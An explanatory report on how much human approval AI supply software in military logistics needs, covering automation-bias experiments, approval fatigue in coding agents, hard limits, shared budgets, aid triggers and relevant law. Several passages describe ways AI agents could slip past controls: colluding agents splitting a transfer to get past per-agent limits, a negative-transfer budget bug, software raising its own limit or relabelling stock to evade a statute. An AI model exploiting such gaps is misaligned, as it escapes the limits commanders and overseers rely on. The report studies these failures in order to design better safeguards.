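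*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They were then given advice, which was sometimes wrong, and told it came from an AI or a human analyst. After that, they could change their answer. A comparison group of 702 young people with some university education, from nine countries, had done the same task in 2022.

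In the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it more.

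Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure is probably much too high, because the count seems to include rounds in which correct advice matched the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to reject. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is about the number expected if each cadet had five easy rounds and 44% of those rounds came with AI advice.

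A larger study found distrust of AI among serving soldiers. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments that tested a rebuilt version of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference was larger when the strike would do more collateral damage and disappeared when participants got more detailed information. Shereshevsky gives no effect sizes and warns against relying too much on a single study.

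People who distrust software can still misjudge its recommendations. The Israeli results concern how willing participants were to approve strikes, so they can't show whether participants rejected the bad ones. The Australian Army Research Centre ran realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and found that people may give an AI tool's output no weight, in which case the army gets no benefit from the tool it paid for.

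Soldiers were careful in these experiments because the stakes were high. Routine supply work mostly lacks such stakes, so people are unlikely to hesitate before approving a box of oil filters.

### The fiftieth prompt

Programmers who use AI agents already approve actions one after another all day, so their behavior is probably a better guide to how a supply office would handle approvals. Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't show whether users review the requests carefully, since most of the commands are probably safe.

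Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only six commands that the check had missed, so using both would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937.

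Anthropic makes the product and published these figures to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with the automated check. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. A supply officer whose own unit will run short might read more carefully, but a clerk could plausibly be less alert on the 400th order of a shift than on the fourth.

Many users also remove approval steps themselves. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a broad class of commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. If an army required approval for every order, its busiest offices could find a way around the requirement within a year.

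A shorter approval queue won't help if the approver has nothing to check the proposal against. US Army depot staff kept confirming an inflated forecast for a tank part. They needed a separate source, such as a count of the tanks due for repair.

BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which people relied less blindly on an AI tool when they saw several ratings of each candidate instead of one overall score. Reminding them that they were responsible for the decision didn't help. This second result weakens the argument that having to sign for a decision makes people careful. An officer who signs for 480 orders a day can be blamed for any of them but can't realistically prevent most of the mistakes.

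Planners can also have an incentive to approve the software's recommendations. A unit will complain within hours if a planner blocks a good delivery, but the mistake of approving a bad one may never be discovered, and the planner can always say that the software recommended it.

Reliable software makes human approvers more likely to miss its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people missed more of a machine's errors when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A planner who has seen 2,000 correct proposals in a row has little reason to study the next one. Headquarters could measure how well approvers catch errors by slipping a few false orders into the queue, as Anthropic's testers experienced, and counting how many they stop. If they stop one in seven, the army is getting very little from requiring approval.

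### One tanker, one day or one rule

A person can approve each action, a whole plan or the rules the software follows. In a brigade with 40 fuel deliveries a day, a planner might approve each delivery, the day's schedule or the settings that determine which units' shortages take priority.

| What a person approves | What the person can notice | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| One delivery | The meeting point is under fire | Charlie will run dry because this tanker went to Bravo |
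| The day's schedule | Charlie gets nothing until evening | One wrong fuel reading among 40 |
| The rules | The program values Charlie's shortage too low | A situation that nobody imagined when setting the rules |

People seem to think more carefully when they approve a plan than when they approve single actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run a command. Part of the gap may come from taste, since a plan contains more to disagree with. Still, a plan shows the tradeoffs together and takes much less time to approve than separate orders. Checking 40 orders at five minutes each would take over three hours, so a planner could spend a full hour on one schedule and still save time.

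Approving the rules is the only option that works at very large scale, because no staff could approve a million stock decisions one at a time. A few managers can still check whether the system behaves sensibly. The Chinese online retailer Alibaba uses an AI system called DeepStock to manage stock for more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. According to Columbia Business School, DeepStock learned behavior that experienced managers expect, such as not placing a large order when stock is already high. It reduced the time that goods sat in warehouses without causing more shortages. However, DeepStock was managing stock for civilian sales, and rules that work for a military depot in peacetime may fail when a war begins.

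### Which decisions gain from approval

Approval is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes by delaying or blocking good orders, after counting the cost of staff. Suppose 10 of the agency's 10,000 daily orders contain a serious mistake. If approvers catch 14% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, they stop 1.4 bad orders a day. If they also wrongly block 1% of the good orders, they hold up about 100. A bad order would have to do about 70 times as much harm as a blocked good one for approval to break even, before counting the salaries of 21 people.

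Suppose a command considers 100 proposals over several years to move scarce missiles from one region to another, and 10 are bad. Senior officers with time and their own sources of information might catch five of the bad ones and wrongly block nine of the good ones. Requiring their approval would then reduce total harm if a bad move does more than 1.8 times as much harm as blocking a good one. A move that leaves a region without missile defenses could easily be that harmful.

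These figures are invented, but there would still be a large difference between them if they were quite inaccurate. Approving each order adds little to routine restocking. Approval is much more useful when the software has no relevant history, as with a new vehicle or the start of a campaign, or when a shipment may have been lost. It is also useful when a move takes supplies from one commander to give to another, empties a reserve, or could look to an enemy like preparation for an attack. In these cases the approver should know about the fighting or the politics, because a clerk who sees only the software's screen can't add much.

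Urgent deliveries are the hardest case, because a mistake and a delay can both kill people. If a unit will run out of blood in two hours and the radio link is down, waiting for a distant headquarters to approve a delivery is probably worse than letting the software send it. A commander could approve that delivery the evening before, on the condition that it goes ahead only if the link fails.

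## What limits could replace approval of each decision?

People can approve the rules the software must follow instead of approving every order. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate authority this way. Under the scheme it proposes for AI agents, the software acts alone when an action is clearly within its authority and asks a person when the action is at the edge of that authority. It escalates anything further out or takes no action. The more serious the action, the surer the software has to be that the rules allow it.

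An accountable person should set the limits, and only people should be able to change them, as Ghanem (2026) proposes for software security in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. Otherwise a program that kept hitting its fuel limit could raise it. If an action is outside the limits and too urgent to wait for approval, Ghanem would not let the machine take it. That is harder to accept for blood supplies, because failing to send blood can also kill people.

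Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) say in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* that a delegation policy should state both what people hand over and how they take back control. For example, a planner who takes over at midnight needs to know which tankers the software has already sent.

### Thresholds in the American supply system

The US military already uses such rules for ordinary requests. Under the Defense Logistics Agency's *Requisitioning* (2025), every request has a priority from 1 to 15, based on the unit's importance and the urgency of its need. Commanders must personally review every request in the highest of three urgency grades and certify that the unit can't do its mission without the item. Reviewers whom the commander has named in writing review requests in the second grade. Routine restocking needs neither kind of review.

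The most urgent requests require the most paperwork because a high priority takes stock away from someone else. Software also checks for abuse. Only certain units may use priorities 1, 4 and 11, and if another unit does, the system flags the request or, where the rules allow, lowers its priority automatically. Urgent medical supplies get priority 3 regardless of the unit's importance.

A supplier can also hold a request for an unusually large quantity and ask the unit to confirm it. US forces normally have 30 days to reply, and if they don't, the system cancels the request. This check could catch an order for 500 pumps that should have been for 50. It would be much less useful in the first weeks of a war, when nearly every request would look unusually large.

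The U.S. Army's *Department of the Army Government Purchase Card Operating Procedures* (2024) control small purchases with spending thresholds that rise in emergencies, a list of banned purchases, and a search of the records afterwards.

### Sorting the decisions

When software makes the decision, an army should consider priority and quantity, but also how easily it could reverse the decision, how scarce the item is, how much harm a mistake would do, and what an enemy would see.

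*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on the action and how hard it is to undo in practice, not on who authorized it. Interceptors sent to another continent are no easier to bring back if a general approved the move. Reversibility also changes with time. A planner can cancel a fuel order with no waste before the tanker loads, or with a few hours of wasted driving once it is on the road, but cannot reverse the order after the company has burned the fuel.

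Scarcity changes as well, for example when a brigade loses tankers, so it makes more sense to sort decisions than items.

It is safer to require approval for a decision that does badly on any of the four properties than to score each property and add up the scores. With a total score, a shipment of blood to the border might pass because it is small and trucks could bring it back, even though an enemy may read it as preparation for an attack. When there is no time for approval, somebody has to decide in advance exactly what the software may do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse, which get standing permission, from sensitive ones, for which permission lasts only as long as the task.

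### Seven hard limits

A hard limit is a rule that the software can't override.

A spending cap stops a program from buying without end after one bad forecast, and caps cut AI agents' costs in the Beer Game. But price is a poor measure of military importance, and a cap based on peacetime purchases will block orders that a war makes necessary. The code that enforces a cap can also have bugs. *Concordat* (2026), which describes software for coordinating AI agents, reports a bug in an early version that let one agent transfer a negative amount from its budget to another's. An agent with $1,000 could transfer −$500 and have $1,500 left, until the next version fixed the bug.

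A minimum stock keeps the software from emptying a depot to meet today's requests, but it depends on accurate stock records. If the records show 600 shells but 200 are unusable, a minimum of 500 may protect only 300 good ones. A minimum can also leave shells in a depot while a battery under attack runs out. The Defense Logistics Agency addresses this by linking the minimum to priority. Managers reserve critical items for requests with priorities 1 to 3, and those requests can take the last one in stock.

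A limit on how much stock the software may move per day means that a false report can misplace only part of the stock before somebody notices. Like damping, the limit also slows the response to true reports. If the software may move 5% of the original reserve each day, it can still empty the reserve in 20 days, so a daily limit needs a monthly one as well.

Forbidding certain locations keeps supplies out of places where they would be easy to attack or would alarm a neighbor. Such a rule would have excluded the cheap Eastern European sites that RAND's researchers had to rule out themselves. The map of forbidden locations can go out of date, because a safe depot may come within range of enemy guns when the front moves. A program that minimizes delivery time will also tend to pile up supplies just outside the forbidden zone, where an enemy who guesses the boundary will know to look for them.

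A waiting period lets people veto an order before it takes effect. It does nothing if nobody reads the orders, and 40 orders in a 30-minute window leave 45 seconds for each. A period based on how long the delivery can wait would work better. If a unit has fuel for seven hours and the tanker needs six to arrive, planners can have one hour to object.

Authority can also expire when communications fail. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that delegated authority should narrow as the evidence gets thinner, and for fuel a commander can calculate how fast that happens. If Bravo could be burning 100 gallons an hour more than the software assumes, a commander who can tolerate an error of 1,000 gallons would let the authority last ten hours. But an enemy can then stop the software from acting by jamming it for ten hours, probably during the kind of attack the army bought it for.

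Whenever a limit stops the software, the brigade needs a safe fallback plan, because its troops still need food and fuel. The best fallback is probably a simple delivery schedule that people have approved beforehand. Such a schedule kept the Marines at Khe Sanh supplied for 77 days. The schedule fails if it relies on a bridge that no longer exists. It also needs its own reserved stocks, so that the software doesn't send the fuel it depends on elsewhere.

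### Fifty orders within the rules

A limit can hold for every individual order and still fail to protect a reserve. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives an example in which two AI agents share a budget of 10 and neither can see what the other spends. Each spends 6, which appears to be within budget, but together they spend 12.

Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated the same problem with 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses in a day. On a normal day the agents bought at different times, but a price warning prompted all of them to buy at once. Every order was within its limit, yet losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that amount. The individual limits kept losses within the tolerance when there were ten agents, but with 1,000 agents the losses were 48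 times the tolerance.

Limiting how much each program can draw may not protect a shared reserve. Suppose a division has 4,000 shells in reserve and eight batteries, each with software that may draw 600 a day. If a report of an approaching attack leads all eight programs to request their full allowance, they will request 4,800 shells and empty the reserve before the battle starts, even though each stayed within its limit. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for the use of AI agents, therefore recommends that organizations authorize the combined effect of simultaneous actions as well as each action.

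One remedy is a shared account that every program must check before sending an order. In Mohammadi's main simulation, the account kept losses within the tolerance at every fleet size. But it let through only 14% of the sudden burst of purchases, and because it was then full, it blocked ordinary purchases until the next period. When a supervisor could approve a limited number of extra orders, the flow after the burst recovered to 93%.

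The account also made cheating harder. When colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders, all of it got past the individual limits, but only $459,000 got past the account. But the account has to charge each order correctly. When it charged half the proper amount, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. A military account that counted pallets would have a similar problem, because it would charge the same amount for a pallet of blood as for a pallet of bottled water.

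A shared account also needs a working network. When the network fails, the division can switch to a fixed share of 500 shells per battery.

### Aid released on a forecast

Humanitarian agencies already release aid money automatically, and they publish some of their failures. The United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) agrees in advance on a forecast threshold, a sum of money and a list of projects. When the forecast reaches the threshold, an automated process pays for the projects. CERF (2025) reports that it has paid out $147 million this way since 2020. In October 2025, the plan for Cuba took effect within four minutes of the forecast reaching its threshold, five days before Hurricane Melissa made landfall there. Only the payment is automatic, and people still have to buy and deliver the supplies.

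The same hurricane had already triggered CERF's plan for Haiti, so one storm used up two promises of $4 million within days. CERF watches for this by comparing its total promises with its available cash, which is in effect an account that all its plans share.

Triggers sometimes miss a disaster. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Peer review of 510's typhoon model and its use in the Philippines* describes Super Typhoon Rai, which struck in December 2021. The UN had endorsed a trigger plan for such storms three months earlier, but Rai strengthened so quickly that the forecasts didn't show the scale of the damage until it was too late, and they never reached the plan's threshold. The storm damaged 1.9 million homes and killed hundreds of people.

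False alarms also occur. The IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025) covers a scheme of small, simplified plans run by the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation. Five plans had been activated by June 2025. In two cases the hazard did not arrive, and in two others the activation came much later than planned, so only one plan provided the intended warning. A cap of 220,000 Swiss francs per plan limited the cost of each false alarm.

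Thompson and Gibbins (2026) argue in *Managing basis risks effectively* that any working trigger will produce false alarms. If a plan starts when there is a 75% chance of a flood, and the forecast probabilities are accurate, a quarter of activations will be false alarms. At that rate, a scheme would have two or more false alarms in its first five activations about 37% of the time, so the Red Cross record is too short to prove that the triggers were bad. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but leave less time to act.

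Acting on a forecast is riskier if its probabilities are wrong. Thompson and Gibbins conclude from 28 survey responses and six interviews that aid agencies don't routinely test their forecasts on the outcomes that matter for their decisions. They suggest using less certain forecasts for cheap preparations that nobody will regret. An army could likewise load its trucks when the forecast chance of attack reaches 40% and send them when it reaches 75%.

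A person can also approve a shipment on a condition. Two days before a cyclone reached Mozambique, the UN's relief chief approved $4 million from a UN emergency fund on condition that the wind was still dangerous at the coast. It was, and the money became the fund's fastest rapid-response payment, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *How OCHA's anticipatory approach to predictable shocks is speeding up post-disaster response*. A commander could similarly approve tonight's blood delivery in advance, to go ahead if the radio link fails.

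Some aid schemes, such as the Start Fund, still rely on a committee to release money. The Start Fund's committee is slower and less consistent than a trigger, but it has released money ahead of a disease outbreak in Madagascar and a surge of people crossing the border into Costa Rica, neither of which a weather trigger would have caught. Military triggers would probably do worse than humanitarian ones, because an enemy, unlike a storm, may try to set off false alarms.

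### Testing before delegation

Before letting the software send orders, an army can run it alongside its human planners and compare the two sets of orders. To be about 95% confident that serious errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000 decisions, the army would need some 3,000 decisions without a serious error (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A brigade with 40 fuel deliveries a day would reach that number in 75 days, but if the software proposed moving scarce missiles twice a week, it would take almost 29 years. A trial therefore can't provide this kind of evidence for rare decisions, which is a good reason to keep requiring approval for them.

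Testers can work faster by replaying past operations, giving the software the reports that planners had at the time and seeing what it would have ordered. But the records show what units used, which depended on what they received. A company that ran out of fuel at noon burned none in the afternoon, so if testers treat the fuel it used as the fuel it needed, a delivery that was too small will look sufficient.

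Stress scenarios cover events that aren't in the records. Testers can simulate tripled demand, a destroyed depot, a false report, a network outage, or every unit's software reacting to the same warning at once. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre recommends running regular simulation exercises for trigger-based aid and updating the triggers as risks change.

An army might also use a second AI model to check the first one's plans. Ghanem suggests measuring whether the two share blind spots:

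ratio = share of the planner's own errors that the checker misses ÷ share of other errors that it misses

If a second model that checks the plans misses 10% of the errors testers plant but 40% of the planner's own, it adds much less safety than the test with planted errors suggested. A fixed rule, such as rejecting any plan that uses more fuel than the depot holds, isn't prone to the model's mistakes, but it catches only the errors that somebody anticipated.

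### After the order goes out

Ghanem argues that people catch more errors by auditing a sample of well-limited actions than by trying to approve an overwhelming number of actions. Suppose the software issues 400 orders a week, four of them bad, and an auditor examines 20 at random and recognizes any bad order among them. The chance of finding at least one is about 19% in one week and 87% over ten weeks. Audits are therefore good at finding faults that recur, but they will usually miss a single disastrous order.

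The auditor needs a log of the data the software had, the limits in force, the options it rejected and the orders that a limit blocked. The US Army's parts-forecasting software kept no record of its old data. Blocked orders deserve particular attention because a limit that blocks orders every day means either the software or the limit is wrong.

An emergency stop is a weak substitute for limits that work in advance. In Mohammadi's simulation, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when the stop reacted to them instantly. When the delay was as long as the burst of purchases, they ended at 2.2 times, only slightly better than the 2.4 with no stop. Ghanem recommends drills to measure how long a halt takes. A supply drill should continue until the trucks have turned around, because that can take much longer than stopping the software.

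The software's permission to act without approval should also expire unless someone renews it. CERF initially endorses a plan for two years. An army at war would need a much shorter period, since a brigade can lose half its vehicles in a week.

### A delegation table for a fictional brigade

This table is an illustration. The brigade has ten tankers and three artillery batteries, and all the quantities are invented.

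| Item | What the software may do alone | Hard limits | What needs approval | If the link to headquarters fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rations | Restock any unit to five days' supply | The brigade keeps three days' supply in reserve | Any use of the reserve | Carries on for three days, then follows a fixed schedule |
| Fuel | Send tankers to companies that are running low | No more than four tankers out at once; 20,000 gallons stay in the depot | A fifth tanker; a new forward fuel site; any delivery that would leave another company short | Carries on for ten hours, then follows a fixed schedule |
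| Artillery shells | Even out stocks among the batteries | 100 shells a day and 500 a month for all three batteries together | Any use of the brigade's reserve | Stops at once; each battery may draw a fixed share of the reserve |
| Blood | Replace blood that is about to expire | Existing medical sites only; no increase in the total held forward | Any increase in the total held forward | Sends one delivery that the commander approved in advance, then stops |

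Rations get the loosest rules because they keep for a long time and the next delivery can correct most mistakes. The three batteries share the limits on shells, so they can't each use up a separate allowance after the same report. If the software moves 100 shells a day, it reaches the monthly limit after five days, and a planner then has to find out why one battery keeps running short.

The software can replace old blood without changing the total near the front, so an enemy who counts it learns nothing new. A larger stock needs approval from an officer who can judge how it would look to the enemy. The emergency delivery might be 20 bags for one named aid station, sent only if the station reports casualties and the link to headquarters has been down for 30 minutes. An enemy who faked the report and jammed the link could still trigger the delivery, but would misdirect only those 20 bags.

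The fuel limit has a flaw that might not show up in an exercise. If an attack destroys six of the ten tankers, a limit of four would let the software send out every tanker the brigade has left. If the limit were 40% of the working tankers, the software could send only one.

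## What do law and policy require?

None of the main American, British, NATO or UN texts on military AI requires a person to approve every supply order that software issues. Older laws on military stocks, spending and war limit the software more, though their drafters didn't have it in mind. These laws reserve some decisions for particular officials and forbid some outcomes whether a person or software decides.

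### Stock that Congress has fenced off

Congress has restricted the use of prepositioned stocks since 2006. Under section 2229 of GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces* (with notes up to December 2024), the head of a military department such as the Army may divert materiel from these stocks only to directly support a contingency operation, provide humanitarian aid, or follow a change in the Pentagon's policy on prepositioning. A contingency operation is, roughly, one that the secretary of defense expects to involve fighting, or one for which the government calls up reservists. The secretary must report any change in the prepositioning policy to Congress's defense committees before it takes effect.

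A program working for the Army presumably has no more authority than the Secretary of the Army. Suppose it calculates that brake parts stored in South Korea would get 30 idle trucks in Texas running. In peacetime, sending the parts could be an illegal diversion even if the calculation is correct. During a contingency operation, the same shipment might be legal, but only if it directly supports the operation. Software can look up whether an operation has begun, but a lawyer should decide whether the trucks in Texas directly support it. The safest hard limit would therefore block every withdrawal until an official has entered the operation and the units it covers.

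Small moves are harder to classify. If a program shifts a few pallets from one region to another every week, the stocks may look very different after two years, even though nobody decided to change the policy or told Congress. It isn't clear whether that would break the law. A companion section, 2229a, calls for an annual report that lists the major equipment taken from the stocks and describes how the forces used it. That report would be hard to write without a log of the software's orders.

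Army headquarters must agree before the floating stocks move. This rule is an Army procedure, so the Pentagon could let software make that decision without asking Congress to change a law.

### Money

Under the Antideficiency Act, US officials may not commit more money than Congress has made available, and an official who knowingly and willfully does so can go to prison for up to two years. Software can't be held criminally liable, so an official has to make sure it checks the fund's balance before placing an order. If several programs spend from the same fund, they also need a shared record of that balance.

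Another law limits how much the Pentagon can buy. According to the text on PolicyRisk, section 3070 of title 10 bars using a stock fund for purchases that would probably leave more than two years of operating stocks on hand, or five years for ship repair. That text predates the fiscal 2026 defense act, which changed many purchasing rules. The head of a buying office could exceed the limit after determining in writing that the purchase was necessary, such as to guard against a known supply risk. If a fleet uses 50 pumps a year and has 70 in stock, software could buy 30 more, but the 31st would need that written decision.

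The two-year limit doesn't count stock that the Pentagon labels as war reserves. Many items aren't ordered at all in a typical year. If a program measured operating stocks by past demand alone, even one spare of such an item could exceed the limit unless it was labeled a war reserve. Software allowed to change the labels could therefore get around the law without breaking any rule in its code.

These laws don't stop software from buying parts by itself within the limits. Under the E-SIGN Act of 2000, the general US law on electronic contracts, a contract isn't invalid just because an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it binds.

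### Another country's warehouse

Armies need a host country's consent to store supplies there, and the terms vary by agreement. Under the 2014 Enhanced Defense Cooperation Agreement, US forces may keep supplies at agreed sites in the Philippines, but not nuclear weapons. They must tell the Philippine armed forces in advance how much they plan to bring, when it will arrive and who will deliver it. US forces may remove their stock at any time.

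Software that ships supplies within a day of deciding to move them may leave no time to notify the host country. In 1974 the UN General Assembly defined aggression to include using forces in a host country in breach of the host's conditions. Nobody is likely to call an unannounced delivery of rations aggression, but a shipload of missiles that the host had not agreed to would cause a serious dispute. A move can also do political damage when the host is unable to prevent it, as when missile-defense interceptors left South Korea over its government's objections. A rule that checks only whether a move complies with the host agreement would allow such a move.

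### A depot beside a town

The laws of war also limit where armies may put supplies. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, covers wars between countries. Most of its Article 57 concerns people who plan or decide on an attack, but the article's first rule requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. The Red Cross's commentary interprets "military operations" to include movements made with a view to combat. On that reading, the rule applies when a program routes a convoy of shells through a crowded market.

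Article 58 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the side that may be attacked to avoid, to the maximum extent feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. An ammunition depot is a military objective, and the commentary gives a munitions store in the middle of a town as an example of what governments should avoid, even in peacetime. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. However, the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the siting rule customary law, which would also bind countries outside the treaty.

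"Feasible" leaves room for judgment. Suppose software can store shells in a warehouse at the edge of a town or in an empty quarry that adds 20 minutes to a six-hour delivery. It would be hard to argue that the quarry isn't feasible. But if the quarry floods every spring and there is no other dry building within 100 kilometers, the warehouse might be legal. A program that minimizes delivery time picks the warehouse in both cases, and in doing so makes a legal decision that headquarters may not notice.

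The software would need current data on where civilians are, as well as a map of towns, because people move during wars. A depot in an empty field can end up next to a camp of 10,000 refugees, and the army then has to consider moving the depot or protecting the camp in some other way. Somebody would also have to program the software to take civilians into account.

The treaty also protects medical units, including their depots. Article 12 requires armies to site them, whenever possible, so that attacks on military targets don't endanger them. An optimizer could easily break this rule by storing blood and shells at the same site, which saves trucks and guards but puts the blood beside a lawful target.

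The rules on where to store supplies can conflict with good military advice. Spreading stock over many small sites makes each one a less valuable target, but 20 sites are likely to be near more homes than one remote depot. Neither plan is always the legal one, which is a reason for a legal adviser to review all the sites together before the software starts using them.

### The weapons directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the best-known American rule on autonomy. It sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms. It does not cover an unarmed driverless truck or software that sends fuel to a military unit. If the truck carried a gun that could choose its own targets, the directive would apply to the gun but probably not to the delivery plan.

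US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and it allows a person to set the conditions in advance. Extending the directive to logistics software would therefore not necessarily require a person to approve each supply order.

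The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the president signed in June, ordered the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons policy. The Pentagon had 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so the deadline fell in early September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July, describes the update as pending and says that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "agentic warfare". A looser definition could extend the policy to planning software that helps run a battle, but there is no sign that the Pentagon wants it to cover software for ordinary supply.

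In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. Shortened testing would matter for logistics software too, and the Pentagon's broader AI policy already encourages it.

### Speed as a policy

The Department of War (2026), as the defense department now calls itself, issued an AI strategy on January 9 that applies to the whole department and has no rule on human approval. The department writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Under the strategy, officials must eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation, and a new board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

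That power makes the difference between laws and internal rules much more important. The board can't waive section 2229 or the Antideficiency Act, but it could, at least in principle, waive a Pentagon rule that commanders review urgent requests, or a testing requirement for supply software. Approval steps that exist only in policy may therefore be the least secure protection, because officials under pressure to move quickly can remove them without a vote in Congress.

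The memo also calls for the Pentagon to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. If a brigade tested a model on its 40 daily fuel deliveries for 30 days and found no serious errors, it could conclude only that such errors occur in fewer than about one in 400 decisions. Meeting the one-in-1,000 standard would take 75 days without a serious error. If the developer released another model before the trial ended, the trial would have to start again. The brigade could avoid this by keeping its supply software on an older, tested model, but that would conflict with a policy that treats old models as a problem.

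The effort's seven flagship projects include Agent Network, for battle management, and Enterprise Agents, which is meant to speed up the use of AI agents in the department's office work. Enterprise Agents is the more likely of the two to bring agents into routine supply. Under the memo, each project has a single accountable leader and is judged mainly on speed, use and effect on missions. A leader judged on how quickly units adopt an agent has little reason to ask how often it should wait for human approval.

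Other instructions call for more caution. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which apply beyond weapons, require staff to exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for the technology. However, the January memo ordered officials to align all existing AI guidance with its aims. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that NSPM-11 calls for standard methods of testing high-security AI systems and a joint strategy for managing AI risk. Standard tests could make fast adoption safer if they cover the failures supply software is prone to, such as counting a lost convoy as still on its way.

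The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, also requires the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and to develop a common framework for doing so by June 2027. That deadline is almost 17 months after the memo that called for speed. The act also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the weapons directive. These provisions don't require a person to approve supply orders.

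Congress may go further. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's version of the next defense bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military plans attacks with AI, and would put some of the weapons directive's testing rules into law. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS wrote. It doesn't define that judgment, and since moving fuel forward is part of planning an attack, a strict reading might include it. A court or a Pentagon lawyer would more likely apply the requirement to choosing targets and timing.

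### What allies and the UN ask for

Britain's main rulebook on military AI, JSP 936, dates from 2024 and covers far more than weapons. NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. The United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the subject in December 2024. The latest international summit on responsible military AI (REAIM) took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 and produced a declaration.

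| Text | Does it reach supply software? | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Only inside a weapon system | Human judgment over the use of force; testing | Binding within the Pentagon |
| US AI strategy, January 2026 | Yes | Fast adoption; fewer barriers | Binding within the Pentagon |
| UK JSP 936 | Yes | Named responsible officers; risk assessment; more senior sign-off for riskier projects | Binding within the UK defence ministry |
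| NATO principles | Yes | Human responsibility; traceability; a way to switch systems off | Political commitment |
| Political Declaration | Yes | Testing for defined uses; senior oversight of high-consequence uses | Political commitment |
| UN resolution of 2024 | Yes | Respect for international law throughout a system's life | Recommendation |
| REAIM declaration, 2026 | Yes, in general terms | Human responsibility; risk assessment; testing | Political commitment |

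JSP 936 is the most useful of these for a supply command because it assigns duties to named individuals with ranks. Someone would have to assess the risks of a British program that moved rations before anyone used it, but no one would have to approve each pallet. The Political Declaration's call for senior oversight of high-consequence uses also fits supply fairly well, since it would distinguish a program that moves interceptors from one that orders filters. But each country decides for itself which uses have high consequences.

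Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that neither country signed the newest declaration, in A Coruña, although China's delegate spoke in favor of "human-centered" military AI. These are the two countries with the most at stake in the Pacific. The United States changed its position, having endorsed the document from the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024.

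### "Any military decisions"

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed on a human role in military AI: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, a Reuters report). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.

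Taken literally, that includes supply, since sending a tanker to Bravo Company and restocking a field hospital are both military decisions. But in the same sentence Bessent said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and he later said the agreement meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A routine fuel delivery is not a major operation. Shipping 48 interceptors to another continent might be major, and moving blood to a border might look like the start of an operation, but neither is an attack. The narrower meaning, which covers only major operations, seems more likely because Bessent returned to it when he explained what the two sides had agreed, and he is the only official whose account gives these details.

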